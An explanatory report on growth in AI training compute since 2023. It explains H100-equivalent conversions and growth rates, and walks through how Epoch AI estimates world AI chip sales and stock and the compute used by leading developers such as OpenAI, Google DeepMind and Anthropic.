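# Growth in AI Training Compute since 2023: Counting the Chips, Sizing the Training Runs, Forecasting the Gains

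## What training compute is and why it became a measure of AI progress

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Today's leading models are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters step by step until the network performs well on its training data. Each step takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions, so researchers write the totals in powers of ten. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public databases of AI models and hardware, estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2e25 operations, or a 2 followed by 25 zeros.

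Compute, data and algorithms are the three ingredients of progress in machine learning. Compute became the usual measure largely because outsiders can estimate it. Companies rarely disclose how good their data are or how they have improved their algorithms, but a few facts about the model or the hardware are enough for a rough count of operations. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) described compute as the "most readily quantified factor" of the three and as a proxy for progress. Operation counts can also be compared across decades. The paper plots programs from the 1950s, which used tens of thousands of operations, on the same chart as systems from 2022, which used nearly 1e24.

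The other reason compute became a measure of AI progress is that it tracks performance. In 2024 Epoch AI called it the best available predictor of broad AI capabilities, and estimated that about two-thirds of the past decade's improvement in language models came from larger scale. Some regulation also uses training-compute thresholds, and Epoch AI gives the EU AI Act as an example. But compute is still a proxy, because a better algorithm lets a developer reach the same performance with fewer operations, and counting operations alone understates that progress.

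### Chips, clusters and the stages of training

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or cluster. The abbreviations look alike, and chip makers add to the confusion by writing "teraFLOPS" for trillions of operations per second.

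An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to do huge amounts of this arithmetic in parallel. The leading examples, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs (the H100 is a Hopper chip), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. A cluster is a set of these chips connected by a network fast enough for all of them to work on one training run.

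Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text and other data. Post-training then makes the pretrained model useful through methods such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. Inference means running a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Inference uses the same kinds of chips as training, so counting a company's chips is not enough to determine how much training it does.

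Training compute, in the strict sense, covers only the run that produced a given model. R&D compute also includes the developer's other training runs, abandoned attempts, data generation and experiments, such as testing designs on smaller models, but it excludes serving users. Suppose a developer spends 1e27 FLOP on R&D in a year and 2e26 of that on its main model. Using the R&D total as the model's training compute would overstate it fivefold. Developers also rent chips from cloud companies, so the compute they use can differ from the compute they own. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* therefore treats the compute a developer uses for research, training and inference separately from the compute it owns.

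### Number formats and the H100-equivalent

A chip's top speed depends on how many bits (binary digits) it uses to store each number. A 16-bit number can take about 65,000 values and an 8-bit number only 256, so the shorter format is less precise, but the chip can move and multiply short numbers faster. NVIDIA's (2022) post introducing the H100 describes two 8-bit floating-point formats. One uses four bits for the exponent, which sets the range, three for the digits and one for the sign. The other uses five bits for the exponent and two for the digits, which gives it more range but less precision. Both formats take half the storage of 16-bit numbers and double the speed of arithmetic. The chip's software can switch between 8 and 16 bits from one layer of a network to the next, so a training run may mix the two.

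The main version of the H100 has a peak speed of 1,979 trillion dense operations per second in 8-bit and about 989 trillion in 16-bit, according to Lockwood's reference table. NVIDIA's specification sheet lists 3,958 trillion for 8-bit, twice the dense value, because it includes the speedup from sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip zeros that occur in a regular pattern in a network. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page, written for users of its cluster, notes that the values without sparsity are half. In publicity material, NVIDIA (2023) credits a server of eight H100s with 32 petaflops (32,000 trillion operations per second) in 8-bit, or about 4,000 trillion per chip, which is again the sparse figure.

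To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). The convention of Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chip shipments, is to divide a chip's peak dense 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiply by the number of chips:

H100e = number of chips × (peak dense 8-bit operations per second ÷ 1,979 trillion)

Each Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100 equivalents (H100e), so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. The A100, the H100's predecessor, has a peak of 624 trillion operations per second and a ratio of about 0.315. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* lists 147,645 A100s for early 2022, and multiplying by the unrounded ratio gives the 46,554 H100e in the same data row.

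Epoch chose 8-bit because it understands that format to be widely used for both inference and training at the major laboratories. The choice often makes little difference. In 16-bit, the A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second and the H100 performs 989 trillion, a ratio of 0.315, which is the same as in 8-bit. The choice matters for newer chips with a fast 4-bit mode, which the H100's specifications do not include. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, notes that Blackwell chips substantially outperform Hopper chips when the comparison uses 4-bit performance.

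The larger weakness of H100e is that it measures only theoretical arithmetic speed. Memory and the links between chips also limit real work, especially inference. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6 times in one year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. A total in H100e is a reasonable starting point for sizing training runs, but it is a poor measure of how many users a fleet of chips can serve.

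### Growth factors, doubling times and orders of magnitude

Writers on compute express growth in three ways. A growth factor is the multiple per year. A doubling time is the number of months the quantity takes to double. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so growth in OOMs per year is the base-10 logarithm of the growth factor. For a growth factor *g*, the doubling time in months is 12 × log 2 ÷ log *g*. With *g* = 5, the doubling time is 12 × 0.301 ÷ 0.699, or 5.2 months, and growth is 0.7 OOMs per year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page of headline statistics, gives this rate for the training compute of frontier language models since 2020.

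The table puts several rates into all three notations, with the formula supplying those that the sources leave out.

| Quantity and period | Source | Growth per year | Doubling time | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, milestone systems, 1952–2010 | Sevilla and colleagues | 1.5× | 21.3 months | 0.2 |
| Training compute, notable models, 2010–May 2024 | Epoch AI | 4.1× | 5.9 months | 0.6 |
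| Training compute, frontier language models, since 2020 | Epoch AI | 5× | 5.2 months | 0.7 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | Epoch AI | 2.5× | 9 months | 0.4 |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | Epoch AI | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 0.17 |

Small differences in the annual growth rate compound. Over five years, compute grows about 1,000-fold at 4x a year and about 3,100-fold at 5x.

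### From 2010 to GPT-4 and the H100

The first systematic measurements disagreed widely. In 2018, Amodei and Hernandez of OpenAI used 15 systems to find that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than elevenfold a year. Lyzhov extended their list in 2021 and concluded that growth had since stalled, because GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program of 2017. Sevilla and colleagues, who review both analyses, attribute the disagreement to small samples and the assumption of a single trend.

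Their own dataset held 123 milestone systems. Up to about 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 20 months, close to Moore's law, the observation that transistor density on a chip doubles about every two years. As deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) became widespread, the doubling time fell to about six months. From late 2015 they saw a separate group of very large models, whose training compute began two to three orders of magnitude above the rest and doubled about every ten months. They were not confident that this group was distinct, because it had fewer than 20 models, which they had picked by intuition and justified afterwards. According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, the paper's success led the volunteers behind it to found the institute.

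Epoch AI repeated the exercise in 2024 with three times as many estimates and recommended 4–5x a year as a summary figure. Training compute for notable models grew 4.1x a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.7x to 4.6x. For models that ranked among the ten largest at their release, it grew 5.3x a year over the full period, but only about 4.2x a year after 2018. The post-2018 figure excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which used most of their compute to generate data from simulated games. Including them lowers it to 3.3x. Training compute for language models grew 9.5x a year from 2017 because they started small, then about 5x a year after they caught up with the largest models of any kind around 2020.

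As a check, Epoch projected forward from GPT-3, at 3e23 FLOP in May 2020, to March 2023. Growth of 4x a year gives 1e25 FLOP and growth of 5x gives 3e25, which bracket the estimate of 2e25 for GPT-4. The rates come partly from the models they are supposed to predict, which weakens the test. The data from before GPT-3 would have supported only a range of 3x to 7x a year. That range puts the largest model of March 2023 between about 6e24 and 7e25 FLOP, a tenfold spread.

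NVIDIA announced the H100, the hardware for the next stage of growth in training compute, in March 2022. Its peak speed was roughly six times that of the A100. NVIDIA attributes the gain to 22% more processing units, each twice as fast, a clock about 1.3 times faster, and a new 8-bit format that doubles the speed again. When both chips use a 16-bit format, the H100's peak speed is a little over three times the A100's.

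H100 shipments began in the autumn of 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained and run on A100s. In March 2023, the month GPT-4 was released, NVIDIA reported that Oracle was offering H100s to a limited number of cloud customers, Meta was using an H100 system, and Amazon was planning clusters of up to 20,000. A single H100 running at its 16-bit peak would need about 640 years to perform 2e25 operations. A cluster of 20,000 would need 12 days at that speed, but a good deal longer in practice, since chips do useful work at only part of their peak speed during training. The computing power added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI links this surge to the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and identifies the H100 as the main chip behind it. Since 2024, quarterly additions have grown more slowly, by about 2.5x a year.

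### From a count of chips to a forecast of capability

A forecaster who wants to know what future models will be able to do can work through a chain of six estimates.

1. The world stock of AI chips, in H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put it above 15 million at the start of 2026.
2. The share of that stock that one developer uses, and how much of it goes to R&D.
3. The largest cluster that the developer can devote to one run. For scale, the largest known site in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had about 1.5 million H100e according to Epoch AI.
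4. The training compute of one run on that cluster, which depends on the chips' speed, the share of it that does useful work, and the length of the run.
5. The model's error, meaning how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to earlier models, estimate it from the compute, the size of the model and the data.
6. The capability that goes with this error, such as a benchmark score or the length of task that the model can complete.

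An error at any step carries through to the end. The quantities in the first four steps are multiplied together, so their errors multiply too. Epoch AI gives most of its chip estimates a 90% interval of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If four successive estimates were each 1.5 times too high, the computed training run would be five times too large, and at growth of 5x a year the forecaster would expect a model of a given size a year too early. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but someone who mistook the H100's sparse speed for its dense speed in the fourth step would, by that error alone, double the computed size of the run and shift the forecast by 5.2 months.

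## How to count the world's AI chips

Most designers of AI chips do not publish how many they sell, so analysts estimate the number from financial data. They start with Nvidia, whose accounts are the most informative and whose chips provide over 60% of the computing power in Epoch AI's sales data.

### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

For each model of chip, the estimate takes one line of arithmetic:

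number of chips = compute revenue × the model's share of that revenue ÷ its average price

In Nvidia's fiscal year 2024, for example, which ran from February 2023 to January 2024, the company's data center division took in $47.5 billion. Of this, $38.9 billion came from what Nvidia calls "compute" and the rest from networking equipment, which Epoch AI leaves out.

Nvidia does not regularly split compute revenue by model, but its executives drop hints when they present results. They told investors, for instance, that by January 2023 the H100 already brought in much more than the A100. From such remarks Epoch AI assigns about 80% of revenue in 2023 and 2024 to the H100 and the H200, a 2024 version with more memory. Most of the rest went to the A100 and to the reduced versions that Nvidia made for China under American export rules. For the price, press reports and analysts suggest $27,000 to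 $35,000 per chip in 2023, with a geometric mean of about $30,700. The result is:

$38.9 billion × 0.80 ÷ $30,700 ≈ 1.01 million H100s

The price range alone would allow anything from 0.89 to 1.15 million.

For calendar 2023, Epoch AI's quarterly table has only 889,207 H100s. The fiscal 2024 figure is higher because it includes January 2024 instead of January 2023, and sales grew about elevenfold between those months. Epoch AI converts fiscal quarters into calendar quarters by assuming a constant rate of sales within each one. Reversing that step gives roughly 162,000 H100s for January 2024 and 15,000 for January 2023, and replacing the earlier month with the later one raises the table's total to 1.04 million. The table also lists 116,423 H800s, the Chinese version of the H100, separately. Adding them to the calendar-year figure also gives 1.01 million, but this is a coincidence, since the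 80% share does not include them.

Price is the most disputable input. Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers, and an eight-GPU H100 server costs about 38% more than its GPUs alone, according to one cost breakdown. Dividing server revenue by the price of a bare chip therefore gives too high a count. Epoch AI thinks the distortion is modest because a 2023 article attributed only about 20% of data center revenue to servers that Nvidia packaged itself. Epoch also sets its price ranges wide enough to cover the effect.

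### A test against Nvidia's own totals

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October, excluding sales to China. The Blackwell figure counts dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Each Blackwell package contains two dies and is usually counted as one GPU, so the usual count would be 3 million.

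| Shipments through October 2025 | Nvidia's totals | Epoch AI's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 and H200) | 4.0 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
| Blackwell (B200 and B300) | 3.0 million | 2.54 million | −15% |
| All chips | 7.0 million | 6.84 million | −2% |
| All chips, in H100e | 11.6 million | 10.7 million | −7% |

The errors nearly cancel in the total number of chips, but less so in total computing power, because the model underestimates the number of Blackwell GPUs, each of which counts as about 2.5 H100e.

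A miss of 7% is small by the standards of this field, but the Hopper half of the test is not fully independent, because Epoch AI raised its Hopper price estimates for 2024 and 2025 partly in response to Huang's statement. Huang also put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, or $25,000 a chip, whereas Epoch AI's split of Nvidia's accounts gives about $126 billion. At $25,000 each, that would be 5 million chips, which would not round to Huang's 4 million. Epoch AI lists rounding, server sales and a cheaper data center chip, the L40, among the possible causes, but does not resolve the difference.

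### Google, Amazon, Huawei and the smaller designers

Google designs its TPUs but buys them from Broadcom, which arranges their production, so the relevant revenue is Broadcom's. In fiscal 2024 Broadcom had $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue and told investors that custom accelerators made up 65–70% of it, or $8–8.5 billion. Meta reported spending about $1 billion with Broadcom, which leaves $7–7.5 billion for Google.

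No seller quotes a price for a TPU, so Epoch AI estimates one by adding up the production costs (the logic die, memory, packaging and other parts) and dividing by one minus Broadcom's gross margin, which is the share of the price left after those costs. At a margin of 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. Epoch AI considers margins of 50% to 65% plausible, which would put the price of that chip between $2,000 and about $2,860 and change the estimated number of chips by a factor of 1.4.

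The mix of TPU versions can affect the compute estimate more than the margin does. Google spent roughly $12 billion on TPUs in 2025. At Epoch AI's median prices, that would buy 4.4 million of the older v5e chips, equivalent to 0.9 million H100e, or 2.9 million v6e chips, equivalent to 2.7 million H100e. Product announcements show that v6e production had largely replaced v5e production by then, but Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with TPU specialists for the exact mix.

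Estimates of chip counts can be far off. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that there were 2.5 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, and wrote in a note in its sales table that it was relatively confident shipments had exceeded 2 million. A month later Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed", which made Epoch AI's estimate about 1.8 times Amazon's figure.

Epoch AI based one earlier estimate of the number of Trainium2 chips on two large data centers that Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic. It estimated from satellite images and company statements that the two sites held about 1 million of the chips. To estimate the total, it assumed that the sites had 70–85% of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips and that Anthropic had 60–90% of all Trainium2 chips. This gives a total of 1.9 million, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. The count at the sites was a sound minimum, and the error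 came from the assumed shares. Epoch AI now relies on Amazon's figure for chips "landed", which could mean either delivered or running.

There is no usable revenue figure for Huawei, so Epoch AI combines other analysts' estimates, which vary widely for 2025. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, projected 152,000 of the Ascend 910B and 653,000 of the more powerful 910C. Bernstein, a brokerage, expected 350,000 of each, and the US Commerce Department estimated 200,000 Ascend chips in total. Epoch AI stays close to SemiAnalysis, whose work is the most detailed, and estimates 530,000 H100e, with an interval of 450,000 to 620,000. At the same conversion rates, Bernstein's volumes would come to about 390,000 H100e, so the interval is too narrow to cover the disagreement among analysts.

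| Designer | Basis of the count | H100e sold in 2025, Epoch AI's January 2026 table | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Reported compute revenue and prices | 6.7 million | Highest; close to Nvidia's disclosed totals |
| Google | Broadcom's revenue, production cost and margin | 2.2 million | Fair; depends on margin and version mix |
| Amazon | At first two data centers and analysts, now a disclosed total | 1.3 million, or 0.7 million after the disclosure | Poor before February 2026, better since |
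| Huawei | Other analysts' volumes | 0.5 million | Low; analysts differ several-fold |
| AMD | One disclosed annual revenue figure and prices | 0.5 million | Fair for 2024, weaker for 2025 |

The 2025 totals lack most of the fourth quarter for Nvidia and Google, and all of it for AMD.

Epoch AI has since added Cambricon, a Chinese designer whose annual report discloses unit sales. After excluding small chips for other devices, Epoch AI counts about 110,000 Cambricon AI accelerators for 2025, equivalent to only 29,000 H100e. The count still excludes chips designed by Meta, Microsoft, Intel and several start-ups. Epoch AI judges that these chips together make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, but describes its research on them as limited.

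### Converting a mixed fleet

Adding up chips from these designers requires a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Suppose a company owns 300,000 chips of five types. The ratios below are calculated from Epoch AI's sales table.

| Chip | Number | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 40,000 | 0.315 | 12,600 |
| Nvidia H100 | 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 60,000 | 2.53 | 151,600 |
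| Google TPU v7 | 50,000 | 2.33 | 116,600 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 50,000 | 0.674 | 33,700 |
| **Total** | **300,000** | | **414,500** |

The B200s are a fifth of the chips but provide more than a third of the computing power, so headlines about numbers of chips can mislead badly. In 2024 Nvidia sold about 963,000 H20s, a chip it had made less powerful for China after the export rules tightened, and together they had the computing power of only 144,000 H100s.

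### Counting at factories, data centers and borders

Another way to estimate the number of AI chips is to count what goes into them. Each chip needs a logic die, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacked beside it, and an advanced packaging step that joins the two. The scarcest of these limits how many chips manufacturers can make. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, packaging and HBM were the bottlenecks in 2025, so they are the most useful to count.

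Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of each part the leading designers consume. These estimates start from the same chip sales, so they are not a separate count, but they provide a check when compared with analysts' estimates of what factories can supply, as Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes. Trainium2 suggests that this check is useful. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley used packaging allocations at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, to forecast 1.1 million Trainium2 chips for that year. Adding roughly 300,000 from 2024 gives 1.4 million, the total Amazon later announced. One success is thin evidence, but the factory count came much closer to Amazon's total than the estimate scaled up from two sites.

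Another way to count chips is to survey the clusters where they are installed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) gathered public data on more than 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, but these covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity. Coverage has since improved. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that its survey of 86 sites covered 44% of global AI compute by September 2026. A survey gives a firm minimum and shows where particular chips are, but it cannot supply the world total by itself, because calculating the share it covers requires an estimate of that total. Coverage also differs by country. The Federal Reserve (2026), which charts Epoch AI's cluster data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

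Customs records are the best source for where AI chips end up. Epoch AI used these records and data on domestic production to estimate in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. Measured by rated speed, Huawei's chips now provide more of China's AI compute than Nvidia's do, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*.

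Raw trade figures are unreliable, though. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) notes that the United States reported only $40 billion of chip imports in 2023, or 3% of the world's. Those imports, plus the roughly 10% of the world's chips that the country makes, account for only half of what it consumes. These figures cover every kind of chip, but the same problem affects counts of AI chips, because a GPU that arrives inside a server is recorded as part of a computer. Trade between mainland China and Hong Kong, which the statistics count as separate territories, inflates the world total. Smuggled chips are missing from the records where they should appear, and Epoch AI uses indictments and press reports to estimate them separately. Chinese companies may also rent chips located abroad, so a chip's location does not always show who uses it.

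### The world stock since 2022

Summing the rows of Epoch AI's January 2026 table gives the following totals for all the designers it then covered.

| Year | Sold during the year (H100e) | Stock at year-end (H100e) | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.28 million | 0.28 million | – |
| 2023 | 1.29 million | 1.57 million | 5.6× |
| 2024 | 5.31 million | 6.88 million | 4.4× |
| 2025 (incomplete) | 11.2 million | 18.1 million | 2.6× |

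The stock column leaves out chips from before 2022, so it overstates growth in 2023. In the last row, correcting for Amazon's disclosure lowers the total by about 0.7 million H100e, and adding November and December for Nvidia and Google, even at October's rate of sales, raises it by about 2 million. The corrected total is between 19 and 20 million, which agrees with the cumulative figure of about 20 million in Epoch AI's description of its methods. The "more than 15 million" that Epoch AI published in January 2026 was a minimum.

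No published count of the whole stock in late 2026 is as complete as this, but it is simple to project one from sales. Sales in 2025 came to about 13 million H100e. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times as large, they will add some 33 million and bring the stock to a little over 50 million by the end of the year. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, the only designer with a recent figure, shipped about 800,000 TPUs, or 2 million H100e, in the third quarter of 2026. That fits the projection, since it is 2.5 times the 0.8 million H100e of a year earlier. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports that the company's AI chip revenue also grew, reaching $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter, more than three times the figure of a year earlier.

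### Why the published growth rates differ

Epoch AI has published three growth rates for the computing power of AI chips sold per quarter: 3.3x a year since 2022, 2.5x a year since 2024, and roughly 6x for 2023 alone. The rates differ because growth was uneven and each covers a different period.

Quarterly sales rose only from 71,000 to 91,000 H100e between the second and fourth quarters of 2022. A year later, with the H100 in full production, they had reached 534,000, 5.9 times as many. From the third quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, they grew by a factor of 2.9. Epoch AI's fit of a single trend to all of these quarters gives growth of about 3.3x a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x, but growth was much faster than that in 2023 and slower afterwards.

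Part of the measured growth also arises because the table includes AMD, Huawei and Amazon only from 2024, so their chips appear all at once. Epoch AI expects little effect on the trend because, it says, these companies made less than 10% of chips at the start of 2024. In its own data for that quarter, however, they account for about 25% of the computing power sold. Sales by Nvidia and Google alone grew 2.9 times between the last quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2024, compared with 3.6 times for the full table.

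The rate since 2024 is the better starting point for a forecast from late 2026 because it excludes the exceptional surge of 2023. Over two years, growth of 3.3x a year would multiply sales by 11, while 2.5x a year would multiply them by 6. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI does not find the slowdown statistically significant and suggests that it may be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had booked no sales of Rubin, Blackwell's successor, by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026.

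The stock of chips can grow at a different rate from annual sales. The stock at the end of a year is last year's stock plus the year's sales, minus retirements. If sales grow at a steady rate for long enough, the stock grows at the same rate. When sales growth slows, the stock's growth slows later, because new sales are still large relative to the existing stock. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 new compute grew 2.7x over the previous year while the stock tripled. An older Epoch AI series shows the stock growing 2.3x a year, but it covers only Nvidia's chips and goes back to 2019.

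### Delivery lags and retirements

A chip that Nvidia has sold may still be in a warehouse. Epoch AI tries to count chips that are delivered and ready to install, but they take time to install and start running. If the stock of chips grows 2.5x a year, a three-month lag between delivery and operation puts operating capacity 20% below delivered capacity, and a six-month lag puts it 37% below. The lag differs between companies and sites, and there is no good public average, so forecasters have to assume one to estimate how many chips are running on a given date.

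Retirements matter much less. Epoch AI thinks a typical chip lasts three to six years and does not subtract old ones from its count. Even if every chip from 2022 and 2023 had been retired by the end of 2025, the stock of 20 million H100e would have been only 8% smaller, since nearly all of it was less than two years old. Retirements would matter more if sales levelled off. With constant sales and a four-year life, a quarter of the stock would need replacing every year.

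### What the H100-equivalent leaves out

The choice of number format used to rate chips can alone more than double the estimated gap in AI compute between countries. The Institute for Progress estimated that, without exports or smuggling to China, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. The range depends on whether Blackwell chips are rated by their 4-bit or 8-bit speed.

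The conversion ignores memory, so an H100 with 80 gigabytes and an H200 with 141 each count as one H100e. The B200 and B300 also count equally, although the B300 has about 100 gigabytes more. Epoch AI separately estimates the total memory bandwidth of the chips shipped, meaning how fast they can move data in and out of memory. Nvidia's accounts do not separate the H100 from the H200, so Epoch AI has to model the changeover from six public data points.

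In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index, which rates hardware on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. By this index, agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, and capacity per H100e grew almost 1.8-fold. Epoch AI considers its H100e conversions most accurate for training, which depends more on arithmetic and less on moving data than inference does.

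## How to find out who uses the chips and for what

The world stock of AI chips is a very loose upper limit on any one developer's training capacity. The chips belong to many companies, which rent out a large share of them, and users spend much of their chip time on work other than training. To estimate how many of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 one developer could put into one training run, a forecaster has to find out how much compute the developer uses and how it divides that compute among tasks.

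### Owners and users

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone owned about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent from these companies and from smaller cloud providers such as CoreWeave. That may change for Anthropic. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's filing for a stock market listing includes plans for its own data centers.

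The user of a chip can change while the owner stays the same. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis with about 280,000 H100e. SpaceX owns the data center and its chips, and its own AI laboratory, Anthropic's competitor SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), had used them until then.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers.

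| Developer | H100e used, December 2025 (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, overlap so much that either could have been first. The figures also depend on which chips are counted as a developer's. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on chips that OpenAI neither pays for nor controls, and Epoch AI leaves these out. Anthropic does pay for the chips on which cloud companies serve its models, so Epoch AI includes them. Epoch AI thinks that counting such chips differently could change OpenAI's or Anthropic's total by 10–25%.

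### OpenAI: from electric power to chips

OpenAI is the easiest of the five to estimate because it has disclosed its computing capacity in gigawatts: 0.2 at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from these power figures in three steps.

1. Correct the power figure. OpenAI rounds to the nearest 0.1 gigawatts and does not say whether it counts only the computing equipment or the whole building, including cooling. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance to the first reading. After small adjustments the median is 1,950 megawatts of computing equipment.
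2. Work out how much computing power a megawatt supports. An H100 draws about 1,450 watts with its share of the server and other equipment, so a megawatt runs about 690 of them. A Blackwell GPU in one of Nvidia's GB200 racks draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e, which makes 1,210 H100e per megawatt.
3. Estimate the mix of chips. Epoch AI assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix as Nvidia's sales, after a delay of up to two quarters for installation. The resulting fleet averages about 890 H100e per megawatt.

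Multiplying 1,950 megawatts by 890 H100e per megawatt gives 1.74 million H100e. This estimate depends on the mix of chips, since the same power would run 1.34 million H100e if they were all H100s and 2.36 million if they were all Blackwells.

Spending on cloud computing provides a second way to estimate how many chips a company uses. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on it in 2025. Epoch AI estimates the rate of spending at the end of that year, divides it by the price of renting an H100e for a year, and gets 1.64 million H100e, only 6% below the estimate from power. The two methods differ more for the end of 2024, giving 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power. Epoch AI prefers the power figures because they describe a particular date, while converting annual spending to a year-end rate requires an assumption.

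### Google DeepMind: a share of a share

Google's chips are fairly easy to count, but the company does not say how many of them DeepMind gets. Epoch AI therefore starts with all the chips Google owns and estimates DeepMind's share.

| Step | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that Google owns | 4.98 million H100e | 4.25–5.85 million |
| Share installed and running | 69% | 55–88% |
| Google's operating fleet | 3.42 million H100e | 2.62–4.55 million |
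| Google Cloud's share of the fleet | 50% | 45–55% |
| DeepMind's share of the cloud half | 35% | 20–61% |
| DeepMind's share of the other half | 57% | 40–81% |
| **DeepMind's compute** | **1.58 million H100e** | **1.01–2.55 million** |

At the median values, DeepMind's part of the fleet is 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57, or 46%.

The even split between the cloud business and everything else comes from Google's chief financial officer, but the two DeepMind shares are informed guesses. The cloud half includes chips that Google rents to outsiders, such as Anthropic, and chips that serve DeepMind's Gemini models to businesses. Epoch AI reasons that Gemini probably used less than 1 million H100e in the cloud half, because Google trailed Anthropic and OpenAI in sales to businesses. The other half serves Gemini to consumers and supports DeepMind's research, but it also runs advertising, search, maps and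 translation.

One piece of evidence on the research part is a $16.8 billion expense in 2025 that Alphabet, Google's parent, describes as mainly shared AI research. That is not far below OpenAI's R&D expenses of $19 billion. SemiAnalysis put DeepMind's training and research at about 40% of all Google's compute, which would be 80% of the half not used for cloud. The rest of that half would have to cover consumer use of Gemini, leaving little for Google's other products. Epoch AI notes this conflict but does not resolve it.

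Raising DeepMind's share of the cloud half from 20% to 61%, with everything else at its median, increases the estimate for DeepMind from 1.3 to 2.0 million H100e. Varying its share of the other half has almost the same effect. Uncertainty about these two shares is why the top of DeepMind's interval is 2.5 times the bottom, compared with 1.75 times for OpenAI. Better counts of chip sales would narrow DeepMind's interval only a little, because most of the uncertainty is about how Google divides its chips internally.

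Meta Superintelligence Labs poses the same problem. Meta uses much of its compute for recommender systems, the models that choose which posts and advertisements people see, and Epoch AI can only place the laboratory's share between 33% and 80%. The main evidence for Anthropic is a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had a reason to make Anthropic look small, but the figure is still high given Anthropic's spending. It is 74% of OpenAI's power, while Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips and a late surge in capacity could explain the difference. The estimate for SpaceXAI is the firmest because it rests largely on SpaceX's statements about two sites.

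### Shares of the world's compute

These numbers are better compared with the number of chips operating worldwide than with the number sold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025 if chips take one quarter to install, and about 12 million if they take two. OpenAI's 1.74 million is 11% of the first total and 15% of the second, in line with the article's range of 10–15%.

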